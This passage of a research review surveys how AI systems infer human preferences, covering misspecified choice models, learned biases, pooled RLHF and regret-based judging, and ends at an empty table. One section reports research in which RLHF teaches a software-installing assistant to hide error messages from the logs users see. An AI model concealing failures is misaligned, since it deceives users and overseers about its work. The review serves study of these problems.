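The main alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which doesn't account for the value of a correct answer. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, so it justified more questions at the same level of confidence. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best threshold in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question, by up to 1.36 points when that penalty was high. It also needed no tuning, while the researchers had to tune the threshold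 separately for each setting.

But the method needs a number for how much a question burdens the user, and the experiments simply set this number. A real person may be happy to answer three questions about a honeymoon but resent even one about a commuter flight. The calculation also relies on the language model's own probabilities, and the flight and protein tests showed how poor these can be when a model answers without reasoning.

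### Asking about what the person forgot to show

A system can waste questions if it starts out too confident in a wrong idea of what a person wants. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee by guiding its arm. They keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. A standard learner treats the whole demonstration as deliberate and may conclude that passing close to people is fine. It then has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

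Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first sort the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no effect on the reward. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the badly taught features, such as distance from the person, so when it looks for the most informative pair of movements to compare, it picks two that differ in that distance.

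The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that. This changes the choice model, because the robot now assumes that the answer depends only on the features it mentioned.

In simulations with 20 combinations of task and badly taught features, the corrected starting point improved the reward over standard question selection by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from discarding the misleading lessons, since ruling out irrelevant features alone helped less.

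Twelve people then answered questions for the coffee task, with and without each of the two changes. Both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

The study made the problem easier than it would be in a home. Participants were told which four things to care about and saw three examples of good movements, so they did not have to work out their own preferences. The robot was also told which feature it had learned badly from the demonstrations. In the simulations, where it had to identify that feature itself, it sometimes discarded something it had learned correctly and needed several answers to recover.

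Narrow questions can also leave the relative importance of features unclear. When only one feature was badly taught, explanations helped for the first few simulated questions but then made the results worse. The answers showed that distance from the person mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with distance from the laptop. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus of the questions as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

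These experiments weaken the contrast between a richer signal and a model of the mind, because the robot learned more from each answer partly by modeling what the person had noticed. Its model was much simpler than the full account of beliefs and plans in the food-truck study.

### When words and choices disagree

Better questions can't help with preferences that a person is unable to report. Someone who has never flown overnight may not know how much they would pay to avoid it. Even a sincere answer may describe who the person would like to be. Sanner and colleagues cite research in which people subscribed to podcasts they aspired to hear but listened to others, and note that people who intend to choose healthy food often don't. In Qiu and colleagues' study, travellers chose the flight that matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, which shows that what people say they want and what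 they choose can differ within minutes.

Which evidence to trust depends on the assistant's purpose. If someone asks for documentaries but watches sitcoms most evenings, their viewing history is the better guide to what they will watch tonight, but their request may be the better guide to what they want the service to offer. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) uses clicks and likes as evidence of what people choose, and written requests as evidence of what they say they want, so that users can change their recommendations by asking. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

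Experiments can easily hide this problem. Sanner and colleagues collected descriptions and favourite films together to make them as consistent as possible. This made the comparison between the two fair, but it also made the study a poor test of how well a description predicts what someone will watch over the following months.

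## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

If an assistant has the wrong model of how a person makes choices, extra evidence can make its conclusions worse. For example, a woman might prefer the vegetarian café near her office to the doughnut shop next door, but wrongly think the café has closed down. She buys doughnuts five days in a row, and an assistant that will order her lunch tries to work out which she likes better.

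Suppose the assistant assumes she knows what is open. In its choice model, people who prefer doughnuts buy them 90% of the time, and people who prefer the café buy doughnuts 10% of the time. Each day she buys doughnuts therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers them by nine. If the odds start even, they reach 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, after five such days.

A second assistant uses the same figures but allows a 50% chance that she thinks the café is closed. If she thinks so, she would buy doughnuts 90% of the time whichever she preferred. The probability of five days of doughnuts is then 0.9⁵, or 0.590, if she prefers doughnuts, and 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or 0.295, if she prefers the café. The odds are about 2 to 1 for doughnuts, and more days of doughnuts cannot raise them above that.

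The first assistant has become more confident in its mistake every day, which makes the mistake harder to correct. If a colleague tells the woman on the sixth day that the café is open, and she goes there, the second assistant's probability that she prefers the café rises to 82%. The first assistant still puts the odds that she prefers doughnuts at 6,561 to 1. She would have to visit the café four more times to bring those odds back to even.

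Statisticians call a mismatch like this misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe several cases in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If someone walks to a closed café, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. A learner that watches someone repeatedly forget and reset their passwords may infer that resetting passwords is the goal.

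They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A fully rational person who cared enough about the task would do it on the first day, because waiting has no benefit. By the sixth day, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random errors was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, the learner attributed all her behavior to random errors, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. A learner that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she did not care.

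### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot separate how a person decides from what they want. Christiano had made a similar point in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). A system therefore cannot correct a wrong model of the person just by learning both from behaviour.

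Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. A pair fits if running the planner on the reward function produces what the person does. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits any behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help.

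Here are four explanations of the five days of doughnuts:

| How she decides | What she wants | What an assistant would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she likes best | Doughnuts | Doughnuts |
| Picks what she likes least | Anything but doughnuts | Anything but doughnuts |
| Follows a fixed rule | Nothing in particular | Whatever is handy |
| Picks what she likes best, but thinks the café is closed | The café's food | The café's food |

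The fourth predicts different behavior from the first three once she learns that the café is open. The first three can predict the same behavior in every situation, even though the right lunch for her depends on which of them is true.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

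- a planner that follows the behaviour as a fixed rule, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does anyway;
- the second pair with a minus sign on both halves.

The same trick with minus signs works on the correct pair of planner and reward function. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's real preferences from their exact opposite.

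A poker example in the paper shows that this can happen with ordinary people. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he has the better hand. The second reward function is exactly the negative of the first. Watching her play when she knows what Bob holds would show which one she has, but only to an observer who assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

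None of this prevents a system from predicting people, because all the pairs that fit make the same predictions. The ambiguity matters when an assistant uses the inferred reward function to do things the person would not have done. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any course of action an assistant might take, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which that course of action is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

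### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

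Part of the argument is also weaker than the title suggests, because the theorem shows only that absurd pairs are among the simplest. The claim that the sensible pair is much more complicated is a conjecture. Critics have objected that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate human behaviour. They add that similar reasoning would apply to physics, where you could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happened, and nobody gives up on simple laws for that reason.

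The conjecture does have some support. A sensible pair has to specify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this a bias, but would call paying more for better-tasting chocolate a preference. A record of what people paid does not show which is which. People also disagreed about which choices were rational when psychologists showed them a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

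Even if the critics are right about the conjecture, the minus signs remain a problem, since the reverse of the simplest pair would be almost as simple. Assuming that people are more likely to do what they want than what they want least solves this problem. Excluding the three absurd pairs takes little more, but mixtures of them would remain possible, such as one in which a person follows a fixed rule on weekdays and has preferences only at weekends. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many assumptions a system needs in practice.

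### Writing particular biases into the model

One way to supply the assumptions is to describe specific biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to an inverse-planning model. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience.

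With k at 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

Only some people see this coming. In the paper's main example, a "naive" walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together, by comparing many combinations of them. From the naive walk it infers that, unless the walker's choices are very erratic, she values the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set off towards it. But she cannot value it very much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

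In the hardest test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. The case was therefore ambiguous for both the model and the people, who may have been evenly split.

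Background knowledge changed what people inferred. Another 120 participants, who had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that she was well informed, gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without this information, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. An assistant that has just met someone also lacks this kind of information.

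Modelling a person's biases can also harm them. An assistant that attributes eating doughnuts to temptation may withhold doughnuts from somebody who just likes them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if a system believes a person is not fully rational, taking decisions away from that person is often a better way to satisfy the preferences it has inferred.

### Learning the biases instead

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can badly misjudge what a person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They simulated twelve people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the first six, one was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and the other two were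 each given to one of the two kinds of temptation. The remaining six had the same traits but also made random errors.

The planner was a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and produced moves. The researchers could run it backwards to find a reward function that explained a person's moves. They scored each learner by how much of the available reward a robot would earn if it pursued the inferred reward function perfectly. They also measured how well the learner predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. The table shows selected results.

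| What the learner assumed about the person | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal person | Reward, optimal person with random errors | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the best move | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Follows the softmax rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from other tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
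| Planner learned, starting close to rational | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Close to optimal, with exact planning instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

This directly tests whether a modest assumption is enough, and the result is encouraging. Starting the network close to rational raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%. Without that start, the score was the same for all twelve people, so the inferred rewards probably had nothing to do with what any of them wanted. The network may have learned to predict moves directly, like the planner in the theorem that ignores the reward function.

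That same network was the best at predicting the optimal person's moves. The learner with exact planning was the worst at predicting them, but the best at recovering what the person wanted. A developer who chose between these systems by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at recovering what the person wanted.

The test favoured the assumption, however, because all twelve simulated people were fairly rational. The method also used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone would give a new assistant, and relied on people planning the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people's biases probably differ between tasks.

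They found that learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but judged this gain much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. For the optimal person, exact planning scored 98%, about ten points more than the learned planners. It fell to 8.7% when the same person made random errors, so its advantage depended on knowing how reliable the person was.

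### Which mistakes do little harm

Theory explains part of this pattern. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied when a learner with unlimited data but a wrong model of how the person decides would still infer a good enough reward function. By a lenient standard, the inferred reward function only has to recommend the same best course of action as the true one. By a strict standard, it has to rank every possible course of action in the same order.

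The softmax rule does well by the lenient standard. A learner that assumes the rule will find the right course of action as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the one that is best in the long run. This holds, for example, for a person who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, even though that person does not follow the softmax rule.

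By the strict standard, the rule tolerates only a wrong value of β. If the true β is 4 and two flights differ in utility by 0.5, a learner that assumes a β of 20 will conclude that they differ by 0.1. All the differences shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This is guaranteed only with unlimited data. With a handful of choices, a learner that overestimates β draws firm conclusions from too little evidence, as in the flight example at the start.

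Assuming that people always choose the best action allows for no errors by either standard. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, where the assumption worked well when the person acted optimally but performed very poorly when that person made random errors.

So random mistakes are often harmless to a learner that expects some, but biases can cause problems because they can make the wrong action the most likely one. The naive walker gives in whenever she passes the doughnut shop, which violates the condition for the lenient guarantee.

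The standard models also fail if they assume the wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards. A small error grows over a long plan. After 50 steps, a reward keeps 61% of its value at a discount of 1% a step and 8% at a discount of 5%. The models also fail if they are wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, as with the woman who thinks the café is closed and so plans around different consequences from those the assistant assumes. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online summary with the same title as the paper, this sensitivity extends to a very broad class of models, including ones learned from data.

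Restricting the possible reward functions, for example by assuming that only a few features matter, makes little difference to these results. A developer who knows a good deal about what people tend to want still has to find out how impatient they are and what they believe.

The first paper could only classify an inferred reward function as right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong it was. Subtracting one reward function from the other is a poor measure, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large difference without changing any decision, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs differ very little but lead to opposite decisions. Using a measure based on decisions instead, they found that a very mild error in the choice model can cause a very large error in the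 reward function. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen with real people.

A learner can also be wrong about what the person had to choose from. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. In the earlier example of bargain hunters and people in a hurry, each purchase of the fast flight multiplied the odds of "in a hurry" by 7.4. If the cheap flights had sold out before the traveller looked, buying the fast one would not be evidence that the traveller was in a hurry. An assistant that did not know they had sold out would still put the odds at about 400 to 1 after three such purchases.

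The opposite mistake usually does less damage. If the traveller saw a flight that was missing from the assistant's list, the assistant would still correctly learn that they preferred the flight they took to the others on the list, but it would learn less than it could have.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Recent work tries to infer preferences and decision errors from the same choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models, not people. The models played three games in which their own gain could conflict with other players' gains, equality or the environment. From their moves, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each of these. At the same time, they estimated how far the model discounted the future, how often it looked only one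 step ahead, how precisely it chose, how much it tended to repeat itself and how often it acted at random.

Allowing for these errors predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. An estimate from one game also helped predict choices in the other two. This is some evidence that the estimates reflected preferences and not just habits, since the games call for different strategies but involve the same four concerns. Estimates from 15 standard tests of preferences did not consistently predict how the models played.

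The researchers instructed language models to take on 24 different sets of priorities, so they could check the method's estimates against the priorities they had assigned, which is harder to do with people. The estimates broadly matched, with some differences between models and games. But a language model may not fully adopt the priorities in its instructions, and its errors may be unlike a person's, so the method still needs to be tested on people.

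Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a limitation that matters when an assistant suggests changes to somebody's work. A programmer may reject a large rewrite of their code because it is bad, or because checking it would take all afternoon. In their model, the chance of acceptance depends on both:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × effort)))

The gain is how much better the user would consider the result. The effort of checking a change grows with its size. The number ρ measures how much this effort puts the user off, and κ measures how consistently they respond. Suppose κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the size of the change, and the effort equals its square. The user accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time, although the gain from the larger change is three times as big. An assistant that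 ignored effort would conclude from those rejections that the larger change made things worse.

In this model, the assistant learns little about a user's tolerance for effort from tiny changes, which anyone can check, or from enormous ones, which everyone rejects. The most informative size is always one the user is more likely to reject than accept, and with the numbers above it is close to 3. An assistant that only offers what the user will probably accept therefore learns more slowly. Zhu and colleagues found that planning with this in mind improved results in simulations where checking was the main obstacle, but they have not tested it with real users.

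### When a rough model still helps

A wrong model can be useful if its errors do not affect the decision. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the learner that assumed perfect choices still earned between 83% and 88% of the reward for all six people who made no random errors, five of whom had biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that these people usually reached the best square, which was all the robot had to learn. The robot car that modelled the driver's goals also did better at first with all eight altered drivers, although its model of each driver was wrong.

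Rough models are also most useful early on, when the assistant would otherwise know nothing about the person. After one day of doughnuts, the assistant that assumes the woman is informed gives odds of 9 to 1. That is overconfident, but a single visit to the café would cancel it. The error grows when the assistant multiplies the odds day after day under the same doubtful assumption. A developer can limit this by having the assistant allow some probability that the choices are misleading, as the second assistant did, but it will then learn more slowly about people who really do like doughnuts.

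The rough model becomes dangerous when the assistant acts in situations unlike those it has seen. If the assistant only fetches the woman's usual lunch from the doughnut shop, she is no worse off than when she made the mistake herself. But if it cancels her café loyalty card or plans the food for her birthday, it extends the error to decisions she would have made correctly.

### Noticing that the model fails

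Comparing an assistant's predictions with what the person does often fails to reveal that the assumed model is wrong. The first lunch assistant expected doughnuts 90% of the time and got them every day, so its predictions gave no sign of a problem. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong could predict fewer days correctly.

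They suggest focusing on the few predictions that depend most on what the person wants. In this example, that is the prediction for day 100. For the lunch assistant, it is the prediction of what the woman does after she passes the café and sees its lights on, because that day would be more informative than a month of ordinary lunches.

Another warning sign is a sudden rise in how much behaviour the model treats as random. This happened when Alice finished her task on the last day, and when the model without temptation was applied to somebody who took the long way round to the café. In both cases the person had acted for a reason that the model could not represent. A system could track its estimate of β separately for different kinds of situation. If somebody's choices look consistent at the supermarket but random whenever a deadline approaches, the model is probably missing something about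 deadlines. Tracking β would not help with the doughnuts, because the wrong model fits those choices perfectly.

A system can also keep several models of the person and check whether they recommend different actions. The two lunch assistants differ in how sure they are, and how sure they should be depends on whether the woman knows that the café is open. Asking her that one question would be more useful than any number of further observations. When the models recommend the same action, the assistant can act without knowing which model is right.

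Developers can test a model before release on tasks where they already know what people want. The highest-scoring learner in Shah and colleagues' experiment got its planner using such tasks. Abels and colleagues fitted preferences in one game and predicted choices in another, which is a weaker check but does not require knowing people's goals.

Each of these checks assumes something about people, as the theorem implies it must. Asking the woman a question works only if the assistant treats her answer as sincere. An observer who saw people flatter their bosses in public and mock them in private might conclude that only public, emotional statements express what people really want. If someone then calmly explained in private that this was wrong, the observer would dismiss the explanation as insincere. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of correction an assistant must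 accept, because an assistant with a bad enough model of people would not learn this from people's corrections.

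## What larger preference datasets do not fix

Developers who train on millions of comparisons also rely on assumptions about people, though these are easy to overlook in a standard training procedure. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but does not correct a wrong assumption about who the judges were, how they decided or what they could see.

### Pooling people who disagree

A single reward function fitted to everyone's judgements at least gives the majority what it wants when people choose between two kinds of answer, but with three kinds it can rank them in an order that is wrong for everyone.

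*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three possible replies. The last column below shows the scores that a single Bradley–Terry model would learn from the groups' choices if each pair of replies appeared equally often.

| Reply | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
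| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | −0.13 |

The fitted order is 1, 2, 3, but group A would put reply 3 above reply 2, and group B would put reply 1 last. The order isn't a good compromise either, since reply 2 has the highest average score. Even unlimited comparisons would produce the same order.

Choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Group A picks reply 1 over reply 2 more than 99% of the time, and group B does the opposite just as reliably, so the two groups nearly cancel out. The order of replies 1 and 2 then depends mostly on how often each beats reply 3, which is 57% of the time for reply 1 and 52% for reply 2. Shirali and colleagues point out that, with the same preferences, the fitted model ranks reply 2 first if reply 3 makes up 2% of the replies that people see, and reply 1 first if it makes up 4%.

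*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a starker case, in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option, by 1 point, and the other 30% strongly dislike it. Standard training favours the option no matter how much the minority dislikes it. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, standard training gives the least weight to the people who are surest of what they want.

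The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes how training scores the model's mistakes. The standard loss depends on how much probability the model gave to each choice, while the sign estimator only counts how often the model scored the chosen option higher. It therefore learns which option in each pair the majority prefers. If people's differences from the average are symmetric, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average score. In the example with three replies, the method would recover the order of the averages, which is 2, 1, 3.

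Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model played these people and judged nearly 44,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12% with standard training to 8% with the sign estimator, even though the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted users into groups and needed to know which answers came from the same person.

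The sign estimator would not help in the 70/30 case, because about 51% of choices still go to the option the minority hates. A member of group A would get reply 2, their least favourite. The estimator improves how preferences are averaged across people, but it does not model any individual better.

Serving both groups requires some record of who made each judgement. Shirali and colleagues prove that developers cannot in general learn even the average reward from anonymous choices. Two judgements from each person are enough for a partial correction, but they conclude that developers need individual reward models to use all the data well. The shared-score methods described earlier provide such models with fewer resources. These methods model the person better, but they represent only what each person wants, not how they decide.

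### What two-way comparisons leave out

To help a newcomer quickly, a system needs to know which tastes go together. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that it cannot learn this from pooled two-way comparisons. The MIT-led team presented the paper at a conference in April 2026, and Nadis (2026) wrote about it in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*.

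Suppose people in two towns rank a thriller, its sequel and a comedy. In the first town, tastes in the three films are unrelated, so all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, people who like the thriller also like its sequel, so the comedy always comes first or last, and the four rankings that allow this are equally common. In both towns, every pair of films splits the population 50/50. A developer who asked a million people from one town to compare one pair each could not tell which town they lived in.

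Asking people to pick the best of all three films distinguishes the two towns, because the comedy wins a third of the votes in the first and half in the second.

The proof covers populations in which people's utilities follow a joint bell curve. For any such population, infinitely many others with different correlations would give the same results for every pairwise choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved that three-way choices are enough to recover the correlations. The number of choices their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a menu but not for every answer a chatbot might give.

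In one simulation, the options were equally popular on average but tastes were strongly correlated. Each model saw how a person ranked four options and predicted which of two others they would prefer. A model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time.

The benefit was much smaller with real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. The three-way model was at most about two percentage points more accurate than the standard model, which ignores correlations, because some options were simply more popular than others. Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model picked tuna and fatty tuna, while the three-way model picked tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike. More diners found their favourite on the three-way model's menu.

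The proof also applies only when the developer doesn't know which answers came from the same person. In the same simulation, a method that linked each user's ratings was right 78% of the time. LoRe and PReF also link each person's comparisons, so the proof is a stronger objection to ordinary RLHF than to them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly concludes that anonymous two-way choices reveal the overall direction of a population's preference but hide some finer distinctions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends three-way or richer feedback because two-way choices can fail to separate groups with different tastes.

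Three-way questions help a system estimate a population's preferences more accurately, which gives it a better prior for someone new. They add no information about how a person arrives at an answer.

### How people judge a sequence of actions

RLHF assumes a model of how people choose. For comparisons between two clips of a robot or a game, the usual model adds up the reward in each clip and applies the softmax rule to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip.

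Suppose a judge compares two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If a crash scores −100 and a scrape scores −5, the first clip totals 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second totals −5. A judge who only added up rewards would prefer the first clip.

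Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, it is:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

The first car started out safe, with a best possible total of 0, but by the end of the clip it could no longer avoid a crash worth −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. A judge who goes by regret prefers the second clip, as most people probably would.

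Whether people choose by regret or by summed reward affects what a system can learn, even from unlimited data. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Choices based on summed reward may not, for example when each clip shows a single action or when judges never make mistakes. In a study with people, the regret model predicted choices better than the summed-reward model and led to behaviour that better fitted the true rewards.

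The remedy is a better model of the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the reverse and changed how people answer to fit the model. Participants learned how a delivery game was scored and then compared pairs of routes. The table shows how often their choices matched each rule with and without the researchers' intervention.

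| Intervention | Summed reward: without → with | Regret: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying each route's total or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to apply the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training them, then testing them on a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's choices fitted the regret rule better than the summed-reward rule in every experiment. Agreement with regret therefore had less room to rise, and it rose only when the researchers displayed the numbers or trained people on the same game. Rewording the question noticeably affected only agreement with summed reward, when the researchers asked which route had "better immediate outcomes". Each group had about 40 people in the first experiment and nine or ten in the others, so the smaller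 effects are uncertain.

Getting people's choices to match a rule more closely did not guarantee a better reward function. After people learned to add up rewards, the system that assumed this rule still often failed to learn good behaviour from their choices on the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of summed reward that Knox and colleagues had proved. People also rated their agreement with this rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

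Training the judges is practical for a company with paid annotators, but less so for an assistant with a new user, who would need the training before using it. The distinction between regret and summed reward matters little when people compare single chatbot answers, but it becomes important when they judge a long series of actions, such as those of an assistant planning a whole trip.

Regret also relies on a questionable assumption, that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a judge who compares a short route along a cliff with a longer, safer one. The short route is better for a perfect driver. If the judge wrongly expects perfect driving and chooses the short route, the trained car may go over the edge.

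A study with human participants confirmed that changing judges' beliefs about a system's abilities changed their preferences. The proposed choice model therefore includes what the judge expects the system to do next, which brings RLHF closer to inverse planning.

### Judging from part of the evidence

Judges can also be wrong about what has already happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed attempt to install it.

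Suppose a user values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −2, and a hidden failure at −6, because they will discover it later at a bad moment. A trusting user thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped. They value the silent log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, so they prefer it to the log with the error, which they value at −2. RLHF then teaches the assistant to hide errors. A user who put the chance of a hidden failure above one in three would prefer the visible error.

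Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally prints no message, a suspicious user may assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want to read, because it gets credit for its work only when the work is visible.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these two failures must occur if RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly the best and the best behaviour does not look best to the judge. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. Compared with the best behaviour, the learned behaviour makes judges overrate it more, sacrifices real value while making them underrate it less, or does both. More comparisons from the same judges would only give a more accurate estimate of how good the behaviour looks to them.

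The researchers propose including the judge's beliefs in the choice model, much as the food-truck model included what the student could see. They tested this with a simulated judge in four versions of the installation task. Standard RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. The version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

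In the fourth case, no choice model can infer from the judge's choices how much the judge objects to turning off error messages, even with a perfect account of the judge's beliefs. This is because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned them off.

The method also requires knowledge of the judge's beliefs, which differ between people. But Lang and colleagues proved that when the judge's choices contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. This is more encouraging than the worst-case results for inverse reinforcement learning. Showing judges more of what happened, or letting them question the assistant, could reduce the need to model their beliefs.

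### Optimising against an imperfect score

Even when judges see everything, a reward model still has some errors that training can exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Before training, a language model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model wrongly scores the third answer highest.

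Suppose the reward model's scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look accurate in most tests. The table applies the earlier formula for RLHF, in which a larger λ means stronger optimisation.

| λ | Share of the worst answer | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
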